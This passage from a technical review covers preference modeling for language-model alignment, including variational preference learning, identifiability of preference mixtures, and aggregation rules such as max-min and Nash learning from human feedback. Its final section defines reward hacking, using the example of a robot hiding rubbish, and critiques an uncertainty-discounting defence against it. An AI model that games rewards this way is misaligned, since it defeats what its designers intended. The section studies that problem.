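$$E_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\bigl[\ln p(y\mid A,B,z)\bigr]-D\bigl(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards vectors that help predict the user's other choice, using the Bradley-Terry formula with scores that depend on $z$. The second is the KL divergence from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, which discourages the encoder from giving a more confident estimate of a user's $z$ than the comparisons justify. For example, if $z$ is a single number and $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution, moving to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.82. Training favors this move only if it improves the first term by more than 0.82.

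The only extra data this requires is several comparisons from the same person. No one has to supply their age, nationality or opinions.

Learned rewards can differ in scale between users, which causes problems when a policy trains on them. If a user always chooses the same way, comparisons reveal little about the scale of that user's scores, because gaps of 5 and 50 predict almost the same choices. One user's learned scores may then be ten times as large as another's, and a policy trained on both will mostly learn to please the first user. Poddar and colleagues illustrate the problem with scores of 100 and 50 for one user and 50 and 0 for another, but those differ only by a constant, so the gap is the same for both users.

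They solve this by replacing each raw score with the average probability that the user prefers that option to the others in the data. The resulting rewards lie between 0 and 1 for every user. This is the Borda count computed for one user instead of the population.

The VPL experiments used only simulated users. In the robotics tasks, different users wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze, put a bowl in different rooms or sort kitchen items by different rules. With VPL, the robot completed more of these tasks the way the user wanted than it did with a single reward model or the distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Choosing the most informative comparisons halved the number VPL needed from each user.

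For language models, Poddar and colleagues made a dataset about favourite pets and adapted UltraFeedback. In one version of UltraFeedback, one simulated user chose the more helpful reply and another chose the more honest one. A second version had four users, one for each UltraFeedback attribute. The table shows how often each GPT-2-based reward model predicted a user's choice.

| Data | Single score | Distribution of scores | VPL |
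|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs that divide the two users | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The other models score low on the two-user data because the researchers filtered out the pairs on which the users agreed. Any model that gives both users the same prediction is therefore right about one and wrong about the other. The filter also makes the users easy to tell apart, because they disagree on every remaining pair. Real people agree about many pairs, and their answers to those pairs don't show which group they belong to. With four users, who agree on some of the pairs, VPL's advantage falls from 25 points to 8.

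VPL copes with mistaken answers. It still beat the other models when the researchers reversed a quarter of a user's answers at test time. When they reversed half, which makes the answers useless, it did about as well as a single reward model.

### Learning a new person's reward in context

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) considers people whose preferences are unlike any in the training data. Its model is a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. It takes some of a new person's choices as input and predicts their next one, without further training and without assigning them to a predefined type.

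They argue that choices alone are not enough to infer a person's reward. In their theory, this reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features, and the network has to work out the weights. The simplified network they analyse averages the feature differences, with a plus sign when the person chose the second reply and a minus sign when they chose the first, and then applies a fixed linear formula. This average depends too little on the strength of a preference. If we code the two choices as 1 and −1, a reward gap of 2 gives an average choice of 0.76, and doubling the gap to 4 raises the average only to 0.96. A fixed linear formula can't correct for this for everybody, so it goes wrong for people whose preferences are much stronger or weaker than those seen in training.

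The paper's introduction says that adaptation from choices is impossible even for expressive transformers with unlimited data, but the proof covers only one layer with a particular linear form. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough varied choices under the same assumptions.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard psychological model, evidence accumulates randomly until it reaches one of two boundaries, which happens faster when the preference is strong. For a reward gap $g$, the average choice is $\tanh(g/2)$ and the average time is $\tanh(g/2)/(2g)$. Dividing the first by the second gives $2g$, which is proportional to the reward gap, so the distortion cancels. This requires averaging over several people of the same type who answer the same question.

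In simulations with GPT-2, using response times raised accuracy on new types of people from 69% to 88%, but lowered it slightly on familiar types, from 93% to 91%. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 real people who had each made 60 to 200 choices between pairs of foods. Of the four chatbot-era methods here, only this one was tested on individual people. They treated a few participants as a new type, and after 16 examples, accuracy for them was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without.

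That is a useful gain, but people can choose between snacks at a glance. Comparing two long chatbot replies takes time mainly because people have to read them, and a slow answer could mean a close decision, a long reply or an interruption. The researchers acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

### Are the components groups of people?

The number of components is partly arbitrary. In MiCRo's experiments, too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads mostly received low weights. Too many also made the router harder to train, and Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads that make nearly the same predictions. With 4, 8 or 12 experts, PRISM beat a single reward model, but this is not evidence that the population contains 4, 8 or 12 groups. On RPR, its eight experts mostly formed two opposing groups.

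It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from modeling disagreement. Several linear heads with a router can represent more complicated rewards than one linear head. If everyone judged programs by correctness and poems by style, one head could score programs and another could score poems, and together they could predict better than a single head even though nobody disagreed. Both MiCRo and PRISM improved on a single head on RewardBench, where each pair has one accepted answer. A single nonlinear reward model of similar size would be a fairer baseline, but neither paper reports one.

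Annotator identities would allow a more direct test of whether a component captures something about a person. One could compute each person's responsibilities from their comparisons on some topics and check whether these responsibilities predict the person's choices on other topics. If they don't, the component probably captures a topic or a style. MiCRo and PRISM can't be tested this way on their current data, because their "users" are attributes.

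VPL is suited to such a test, but Poddar and colleagues say that realistic data from diverse users don't yet exist at scale. The PRISM dataset of Kirk and colleagues, which they cite, collects individual feedback from people of different cultures and would be a natural place to start, but none of the experiments described here used it.

The number of comparisons needed to identify a person's group depends on how much the groups disagree on the questions. If two groups are equally common, and 80% of one and 20% of the other would answer "A" to each question, three answers of "A" put a person in the first group with a probability of 98%. With shares of 60% and 40%, the probability is only 77%. A dataset with three random comparisons per person could therefore contain real groups but reveal very little about who belongs to which.

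## What preference data can reveal about disagreement

A few comparisons per person may not be enough to tell which group someone belongs to, but more comparisons would settle it. Other facts about disagreement can't be learned from any number of comparisons, because two populations that differ in those facts would give exactly the same answers. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely.

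### Three populations behind an even split

Most preference data consist of anonymous forced choices. Suppose people choose between replies A and B and split 50–50. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that three different populations could produce this split. Half the people may firmly prefer A and half B. Everyone may choose A on some days and B on others. Or nobody may have a preference, and people pick at random because the interface requires a choice.

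To separate these cases, they code an answer of A as 1, an answer of B as −1 and "no preference" as 0. Let $v$ be the average answer that one person would give if asked about the same pair many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

- The aggregate preference $\mu$ is the average of $v$ over people.
- The persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of $v$ between people.
- The non-binary mass $\alpha$ is the share of answers that express no preference.

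If people without a preference pick either reply with equal probability, the share of forced choices for A is $(1+\mu)/2$. This determines $\mu$ but says almost nothing about $\tau$ and $\alpha$, which can take any values that satisfy

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

A 70–30 split, for example, gives $\mu=0.4$, but it could arise in several ways. It could be that 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, so that $\tau$ is 0.84. It could also be that 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% don't care, so that $\alpha$ is 0.6. Or everyone could choose A 70% of the time, in which case $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are both zero. Collecting more anonymous choices wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

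### Repeated questions and an option to abstain

Asking the same person again reveals the persistent part. Take two answers coded as 1 or −1. Their product is 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so the probability that they disagree is half of one minus the average product. For two different people, the average product is $\mu^2$. For two answers from one person it is the average of $v^2$, which equals $\mu^2+\tau$. Therefore

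$$P(\text{two people disagree})-P(\text{one person disagrees with their earlier answer})=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

An option to abstain reveals $\alpha$ directly. The even split shows why a developer may need both:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People abstain, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

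Repeats can't separate the last two populations, and an option to abstain can't separate the first two.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from that person's stable leanings, but memory breaks this assumption. If people without a preference repeated their first answer from memory half the time and otherwise chose at random, they would change it in 25% of cases instead of 50%, and the formula would give a $\tau$ of 0.5 where there is no persistent disagreement. A delay between the two questions helps, although people may change their minds if it is too long.

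Even a correct $\tau$ doesn't fully describe the camps. If half of the population chooses A 80% of the time and the other half chooses it 20% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.36. It is also 0.36 if 18% of people always choose A, 18% always choose B, and the rest choose each half the time. Two answers per person reveal only the mean and variance of people's leanings, so a developer would need four answers per person to tell these two populations apart.

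Saravanan and colleagues also stress that a stable difference needn't be a difference in values. Two people who consistently read an instruction differently contribute to $\tau$ just as two people with different tastes do. An abstention is equally ambiguous, since it can mean that both replies are fine, that the person can't judge them, or that the person refuses to compare them.

Statisticians have long had models for one of these cases, the tie. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) list two, Rao and Kupper's from the 1960s and Davidson's from the 1970s. In Davidson's model, the probabilities of A, B and a tie are proportional to $e^{r_A}$, $e^{r_B}$ and $\nu e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With $\nu=1$, the probability of a tie is 33% when the scores are equal and 12% when they differ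 by 4. The model suits someone who finds two replies about equally good, but not someone who abstains because both contain code they can't read, since the gap in quality might be large.

For a single comparison, the guarantee by Saravanan and colleagues requires about 61,000 single choices, 15,000 repeated ones and 960 answers with an option to abstain. This is enough to classify $\tau$ and $\alpha$ as high or low with 95% confidence when each is at least 0.1 away from its threshold. Such bounds are cautious. In their simulations, 512 single choices and at most 64 answers of each other kind were enough to recognise three populations that differed a lot. Those simulations generated people's answers from the same model that the theorems assume, so they confirm the algebra but don't test whether real people answer the second time as the model predicts.

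### What short rankings leave out

Mixtures of reward models ask for more than the amount of disagreement, because they try to recover each group's preferences. Here the same problem takes another form. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four replies and two equally large groups. One group ranks them A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, D, C. Now suppose each person ranks only three of the four:

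| Replies shown | Rankings, half of people each |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC and BAC |
| A, B, D | ABD and BAD |
| A, C, D | ACD and ADC |
| B, C, D | BCD and BDC |

Two other groups, who rank the replies A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, would produce exactly the same table. The people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but prefer D to C in the second. No set of three replies contains both pairs, so rankings of three can't show how the two preferences are correlated. A ranking of all four can show this, and so can two ordinary comparisons, A against B and C against D, if the developer knows that the same person made both.

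People don't always rank replies in the same order, so the theory uses the same model of ranking as the robot experiments, the Plackett-Luce model. With two options, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of $k$ groups is not identifiable from complete rankings of $m$ options if

$$m\le 2k-1.$$

Rankings of three options are too short to determine the sizes and preferences of two groups. Suppose everyone finds B and C equally good. In one population, 70% of people have a 40% chance of ranking A first, and the other 30% have an 80% chance. In another population, 20% of people have a 20% chance of ranking A first, and the other 80% have a 60% chance. In both, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29% and third in 19%. B and C fill the other places in either order equally often, so each ranking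 is as common in one population as in the other.

Four options are enough to identify two groups, and Zhao and colleagues conjecture that $2k$ options are enough for any larger number of groups $k$. They apply their condition to an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which divided voters into four blocs according to their rankings of five candidates. The condition requires at least eight candidates for four blocs, so quite different blocs might fit the same ballots equally well, although nobody has shown that they do.

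### When pairs are enough after all

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that pairwise comparisons of at least five options generically identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups. This seems to contradict the condition above, because a pairwise comparison is a ranking of length two.

A model is strictly identifiable if no two different populations produce the same data. It is generically identifiable if this fails only for exceptional values of the scores and group sizes. Values drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being exceptional in this sense. The example in which everyone finds B and C exactly equal is one of these exceptions, so it is consistent with generic identifiability.

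Suppose two equally large groups have exactly opposite scores, so that whenever one group prefers a reply by 2 points, the other prefers its rival by 2 points. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, however many replies there are, and the data look the same as if everyone were indifferent between all the replies.

The other part is the difference between the length of a ranking and the number of options it comes from. A developer can show each person only two replies and still cover 50 replies in total. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that strict identifiability depends on the length. Rankings of length $l$ don't strictly identify $k$ groups if $l\le 2k-1$, even if they come from a much larger set of options. For generic identifiability, more options can make up for shorter rankings. The results for two groups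 are:

| Each person | Strictly identifiable | Generically identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two options | never | from five options |
| Ranks three options | never | from four options |
| Ranks four options | from four options | from four options |

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of win rates explains why the first row lists five options. When two groups score $m$ options, each group has $m-1$ free scores, because only the differences between scores affect the win rates. The groups' relative size adds one more unknown, for a total of $2m-1$. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, each with one win rate. Four options therefore give six win rates for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine. By the same count, four groups would need at least nine options. This count can rule out identifiability but can't prove it, and the proof for two groups needed tools from algebraic geometry.

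Complete rankings of six or more options generically identify as many groups as the guarantee for robot movements allows. With eight options, the guarantee covers up to six groups, although strict identifiability already fails with five.

Generic identifiability is of limited use in practice, because populations close to a special case are almost as hard to recognise as the special case itself. If the two opposite groups make up 51% and 49% of people, every win rate lies between 49% and 51%. With 2,500 comparisons of each pair, the standard error would be as large as the largest possible deviation from 50%. Identifiability also depends on people following the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, because all the information about the groups is in the precise win rates.

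These theorems concern a fixed set of options that people compare in every combination, whereas a typical chatbot prompt has two to four replies. A reward model takes the text as input, so it can connect replies to different prompts, which may supply the missing information. The groups it finds then depend partly on which replies it treats as similar.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis studied preference groups in language-model training in 2025 and argued in their title for "the necessity of ternary preferences", meaning preferences among three replies rather than a third option for ties. According to Saravanan and colleagues' summary, the three researchers show that two-way comparisons can't identify hidden differences between people in the setting they studied, while richer feedback such as rankings can.

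Asking people to choose among three replies can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose one of the two opposite groups scores three replies 2, 0 and −2, and the other scores them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people pick their favourite of the three, the first and third replies get 44% each and the middle one gets 12%, whereas indifference would give each a third. This doesn't conflict with the two-group result for pairs, which excludes such special cases and fixes the number of groups in advance.

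### Adding replies at the bottom of a ranking

Li and colleagues try to overcome the limit without asking people for anything more. They take a ranking of $m$ replies, have an untrained base model write further replies to the same prompt, and place all of these below the original ones. The Plackett-Luce formula then applies to the longer list. If $S$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over the added replies, the probability of the original ranking becomes

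$$\prod_{t=1}^{m}\frac{e^{R(y_t)}}{\sum_{j=t}^{m}e^{R(y_j)}+S},$$

where $y_t$ is the reply in position $t$. The order of the added replies among themselves doesn't matter. The EM algorithm then fits one small adapter per group. Scoring every reply with every adapter is expensive, so the method computes only a few scores exactly and estimates the rest from their gradients, which cuts memory use by up to a factor of three.

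They compared this with three mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, including MiCRo, on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the four "groups" were criteria, such as honesty, that gave different rankings of the same four replies. In Persona, the groups were 12 user profiles with pairwise choices. Clustering accuracy measures how often the model assigns a ranking to the right group, and ranking accuracy measures how often it then orders two replies correctly.

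| | Clustering: best Bradley-Terry mixture | Clustering: MoPLEx | Ranking: best other method | Ranking: MoPLEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 70.9% | 63.3% | 75.0% |
| Persona | 19.6% | 57.1% | 57.7% | 76.4% |

Clustering accuracy rose by 43.7 percentage points on UltraFeedback and 37.5 points on Persona. The abstract presents the UltraFeedback figure as an average gain of 43.7%.

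The added replies probably account for the smaller part of these large improvements. Without these replies, MoPLEx had a ranking accuracy of 70.7% on UltraFeedback, about 10 points above the best Bradley-Terry mixture. The replies added another 4.3 points.

Adding replies to the bottom of every ranking can't remove the identifiability problem either. The addition is the same whoever made the ranking, so two populations that produce identical rankings before it still produce identical rankings after it. Li and colleagues prove that longer lists identify the groups, but the proof uses the probabilities of rankings in which an added reply comes first, and the method never produces such a ranking. The theorem therefore supports asking people to rank more replies, but not filling in the ranks for them.

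The assumption that added replies rank last is also only roughly right. When the researchers scored the added replies with models trained on each criterion, over 81% were worse than the existing ones, so up to a fifth had been ranked too low, though none reached the top two. The added replies may still help by giving the model more examples of poor answers to train on.

The Persona result has a different problem. A single comparison has two possible outcomes, so for any given pair of replies a model can predict at most two of the 12 profiles. If the profiles are equally common and the texts reveal nothing about them, no method can assign more than 2 in 12 comparisons (17%) to the correct profile. An accuracy of 57% means that the prompts or replies must have differed between profiles, so the model may have identified profiles from the texts rather than from the preferences.

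### The spread of a single reply's scores

Some reward models output a bell curve for each reply, and the width of the curve is meant to represent disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons don't determine this width. If reply A's mean is 1 point above reply B's and their variances add up to 1, the predicted chance that A wins is 84%. A gap of 2 points with a total variance of 4 gives the same 84%. In general, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves every prediction unchanged.

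Comparisons between replies don't fix the scale of a model's scores. This is mostly harmless when one model scores a large set of replies that people have compared in many combinations, because doubling the mean and width of every score distribution doesn't change which reply has the higher mean or which divides people more. It is more serious when people never compare replies to different prompts, because the scale could then differ from prompt to prompt. A width of 2 for a joke and 1 for a recipe wouldn't show that people disagree more about the joke. If a prompt has only two replies, their single win rate can't distinguish a small difference in mean score between replies that people agree on from a large difference between replies that divide them.

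Their remedy is to record two further facts about single replies, which they call anchor labels. These say whether the reply's value is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and above a high threshold $\tau_2$ (thresholds here, unrelated to persistent disagreement). This amounts to labelling each reply bad, normal or good. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points below which a standard bell curve has the same area as the shares of people who put the reply above each threshold. The standard deviation $s$ and mean $r$ are then

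$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 2, and that 84% of people put a reply above the first and 50% above the second. Then $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If only 69% put it above the first threshold, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is 2.

The calculation works only if the scores follow a bell curve. With thresholds at 1 and 3, half of the ten raters would put the disputed reply above both and half below both. Then $z_1=z_2$, and the formula divides by zero. The labels would be more informative than the curve, since "half bad, half good, none normal" already describes the two camps.

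Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better chatbots on four datasets with split votes. But those datasets had no anchor labels from people, so the researchers derived them from the scores of other reward models or language-model judges, with one score per reply. Such labels can fix the scale, but they contain no disagreement between people about a given reply, so the learned width may partly reflect how hard the scores are to predict.

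### Two labels from the same person

Anonymous comparisons can't determine the average value people place on a reply, but Shirali and colleagues find that a little information about annotators, such as which pairs of labels came from the same person, improves the estimate.

Suppose two equally large groups value A above B by 0 and 2 points, so the average gap is 1. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 69% of comparisons, and a single reward model converts this into a gap of only 0.80. If each person answers twice, the developer can also estimate how much the individual choice probabilities $p_i$ vary around the overall share $p$. A standard approximation then gives

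$$\text{average gap}\approx\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{2p-1}{2p^2(1-p)^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

In this example the variance is 0.036, and the corrected gap is 0.95.

The correction can fail when a minority feels strongly. Suppose two thirds of people value reply A 1 point above reply B, and the other third value it 3.23 points below. A wins half of the comparisons, although its average value is 0.41 points lower than B's. If we swap the names of the two replies, A still wins half and people contradict their own earlier answers as often, but A's average value is 0.41 points higher. Both cases produce the same distribution of labels when each person gives two, so no formula using two labels per person could tell them apart. Shirali and colleagues show that the average becomes learnable if the developer has labels from every type of user, which in practice means knowing the groups or collecting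 many more answers from each person.

### What to record

The easiest improvement is to keep every individual answer with a pseudonymous identifier for the person who gave it. Many projects already have this information but delete it when they publish a majority label. Keeping it requires no extra labels and connects a person's answers to different questions, which the rankings of three replies couldn't do. But the identifiers create a privacy risk, because a long list of someone's opinions may reveal who they are.

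Other additions depend on what the developer wants to know:

| Question about the population | What to collect |
|---|---|
| Do people disagree persistently or waver? | A second answer from some people to the same comparison, after a delay |
| Do people have a preference at all? | Separate options for "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't judge" |
| Which opinions go together? | Several comparisons per person, or rankings of at least four replies |
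| How divisive is a single reply? | Ratings in at least three categories from several people |

Full rankings aren't always necessary to identify groups. Zhao and Xia show that two groups are strictly identifiable if the data contain people's top two choices, in order, from four or more options, together with ordinary comparisons of every pair. Naming two favourites is probably less tiring than ranking a whole list of long replies.

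A developer only needs to repeat questions for a random sample of comparisons, asking two people about each one and then asking one of them again. Each comparison then provides one pair of answers from different people and one pair from the same person. With 1,000 comparisons, the difference between the two rates of disagreement has a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points. The developer can then tell whether the dataset's disagreement is mostly persistent, but can learn little about any single comparison.

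The order of the two replies should be randomized and recorded. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference are equally likely to pick either reply. If these people tend to pick the first reply they see, and reply A is always shown first, their choices will look like a preference for A.

None of these numbers shows whether people disagree because their values differ or because they understood the task differently. It is worth taking a sample of the comparisons on which people persistently disagree and asking both sides to write down their reasons.

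## Choosing an action when the targets conflict

Even if a model predicted exactly how everyone would rate every possible reply, a developer would still need an aggregation rule, which turns many people's ratings into one choice of reply, or a way to avoid making one choice for everyone.

Suppose a chatbot can send reply A, which five of the ten raters scored 0 and the other five scored 4, or reply B, which all ten would rate 1.9.

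| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2 | 1.9 | A |
| Average minus 0.4 standard deviations | 1.2 | 1.9 | B |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 1.9 | B |
| Number of raters who prefer it | 5 | 5 | Tie |

Every row uses the same ratings, so more data wouldn't settle which action to choose. Small changes in the rule can also change the choice, since B wins with any penalty above 0.05 standard deviations.

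A personalised system could send A to the five people who like it and B to the others. The average rating would then be 2.95, higher than if everyone got the same reply, and nobody's rating would be below 1.9, so the lowest rating would be no lower than B's. But the system has to infer what each user wants, and some decisions, such as whether a forum removes a comment, have to be the same for everyone.

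### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* argues for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. It first learns a reward model for each group. Then, at each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

Since a policy can randomise, this rule doesn't always select safe replies. If a third reply had the opposite ratings to A, tossing a coin between it and A would give every rater an expected rating of 2. The rule would select the coin toss over B, although every rater would have a 50% chance of getting a reply they rate 0.

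The paper's "impossibility result" compares a policy trained on one pooled reward with the policy that would be best for a particular group. It proves that the group's loss is at least a constant times

$$\varepsilon\,(1-\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population and $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the highest guaranteed loss. But if groups want different things, any single policy falls short of some group's ideal, including the one that the max-min rule produces. The theorem is a good argument against expecting one pooled reward to suit everyone, but it doesn't show which compromise is best.

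In a small experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for two simulated groups. The larger one (80%) wanted positive reviews and the smaller one wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because the larger group had no preference about length and the smaller group had none about sentiment.

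A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy on those choices fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare them with the original model. Each cell gives the win rate by the first group's standard and then by the second's.

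| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The max-min chatbots did much better for the second group than the chatbots in the last row did. However, the max-min chatbots seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gained only 2 to 8 points, and with 50 test prompts the standard error of each win rate is about 7 points.

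### The case for weighted sums

Shirali and colleagues object that the max-min rule isn't even well defined if the data consist of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of a group's scores changes no prediction. Suppose two groups score replies X and Y like this:

| | Group 1: X, Y | Group 2: X, Y | Lowest score: X, Y | Average: X, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, **1** | **1.5**, 1 |
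| Group 2 shifted by 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 4 | **3**, 1 | **3**, 2.5 |

Both rows fit the same comparisons equally well. The max-min rule chooses Y in the first row and X in the second, while the average favours X by 0.5 in both. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores gives the same ranking whatever constant one adds to each group's scores. This is because the effect of raising one group's score by a point must not depend on its starting level, and only weighted sums have this property.

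This is a serious problem for the algorithm printed in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which compares the groups' raw average rewards. An arbitrary constant in a group's reward model could change which group counts as worst off.

Defenders of the max-min rule have two good answers. One is to measure how much each group loses compared with its own favourite reply. In the example, group 2 loses 1 point if the system sends X, and group 1 loses 2 points if it sends Y, so X is the better choice whatever the constants are. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that score each reply independently of the others. Shirali and colleagues mention a method by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis that minimises a form of this worst-case regret. The other answer is to collect ratings with a fixed meaning, such as 0 for "useless", so that nobody can shift one group's scores at will.

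The average also assumes that different people's scores are comparable, which is debatable. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who chooses inconsistently has small score gaps and so has little influence on the average, even if they care a lot and were merely distracted.

A stronger objection to the max-min rule is that it can give a tiny group a veto. If a change helps 99% of people a lot and slightly harms the 1% who were already worst off, the rule rejects it. The result also depends on how the developer divides the population. If every person counts as a group, the person who is hardest to please determines what everyone gets.

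Averaging already protects minorities with strong objections. In Shirali and colleagues' example, most people slightly prefer a reply that a tenth find offensive, and averaging rules it out. Averaging does not protect a group whose objections are mild, or one that every option serves badly. Shirali and colleagues concede that the choice of rule is a social and policy question and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, which a weighted sum allows.

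### How much average welfare can be lost

Even if everyone agreed to maximise average utility, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost as a result. In their model, each reply has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, who prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(b(u_A-u_B))$, where $b$ measures how consistently people choose. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

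If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

The bound is about 1.08 for $b=1$, 2.5 for $b=5$ and 10 for $b=20$. It rises with $b$ because more consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

In the Pell Grant example, suppose the 80% of students who are well off get a utility of 0.05, on the 0-to-1 scale, from a reply that leaves out the grant and 0 from one that mentions it. Suppose the other 20% get 0 from the first reply and 1 from the second. With $b=5$, the reply that mentions the grant wins 55% of comparisons. With $b=20$, it wins only 42%, so a method that picks the more popular reply leaves out the grant. The average utility is then 0.04 instead of 0.2, a distortion of 5.

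Standard RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least roughly $b$, twice the unavoidable amount. It can grow exponentially with $b$ if the policy has to stay close to its starting model, and it has no limit if the two replies in each comparison aren't independent draws. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion in all these settings. NLHF selects a lottery over replies that no other permitted lottery beats on average. The distortion result is for the worst case, so NLHF won't necessarily do better on every question. With only two replies, it chooses the more popular one, so it would leave out the grant whenever RLHF does.

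Personalisation can avoid some of this loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies a system that knows which groups a user belongs to, for example from account settings. Training a separate policy for each group works only if the groups don't overlap. A 20-year-old nurse belongs to both an age group and an occupation group but can receive only one reply. Training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require up to $2^K$ policies.

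The algorithm trains one policy that takes all the group memberships as input. It ensures that within each group, people on average don't substantially prefer any fixed lottery to what the policy gives them. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, and a group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite that the policy is free to choose.

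Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF, so that group got about 93% of the benefit of its best fixed lottery instead of 78%. This improvement depends on group membership predicting what people like. When it doesn't, they prove that no method can improve on the general guarantee.

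### Penalising disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, takes disagreement as a warning that the reward may be wrong. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, such as a cleaning robot hiding the rubbish. To discourage it, the method divides the estimated value $\mu$ of an action by a measure of uncertainty:

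$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the spread between several models' estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the spread between annotators, and the other symbols set the strength of the penalty. With no model uncertainty and $\lambda\beta=1$, the value for reply A would be 0.67 and the value for reply B would remain 1.9.

In the main test, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that gave rewards the designers didn't want it to collect. The disagreement came from three simulated annotators. The agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than an ordinary agent. Its average reward was 1.23, compared with about 166 for the ordinary agent. Singha describes the lower reward as intentional because the ordinary agent's points came from the traps.

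But the goal was worth 10 points, so an agent that avoided the traps and usually reached the goal should have scored much more than 1.23. At the standard 4 points per visit, the remaining trap visits alone would have added about 11 points per episode, before any costs. The agent probably rarely reached the goal, and an agent that stood still would also have avoided every trap.

The formula also works only for positive values, a condition stated in Singha's proofs. If $\mu$ is −2 and the annotators' spread is 2, the discount raises the score to −0.67, so disagreement makes a bad action look better. This limit matters for reward models trained on comparisons because their scores have no natural zero, so a developer could reverse a decision by adding 10 to every score.

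The more basic question is whether disagreement should count against a reply. A penalty makes sense when the disagreement comes from a hidden danger that only some annotators noticed, as in the earlier tests where risk-averse scoring reduced the number of harmful replies ranked first. It also makes sense when a bad reply does much more harm than a good one does good.

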